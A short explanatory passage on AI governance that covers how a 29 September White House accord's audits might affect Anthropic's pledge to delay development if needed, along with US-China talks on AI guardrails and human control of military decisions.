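The White House accord of 29 September doesn't limit the speed of development, but the audits it requires could affect that speed indirectly. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors, and to delay if necessary, depends on strong evidence about them. So far it has had no reliable way to get that evidence. Audits could provide it for the companies that signed, if the results are detailed enough and the other signatories can see them, but not for Chinese developers. The commitment no longer applies if even one careless competitor has a highly capable model.

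Talks between the United States and China have so far produced less than the accord, and neither government has announced a limit on how fast its companies may develop AI. After a summit in September, the American government announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, without giving details, while the Chinese account called for keeping AI under human control. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the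 written statements released after the talks.
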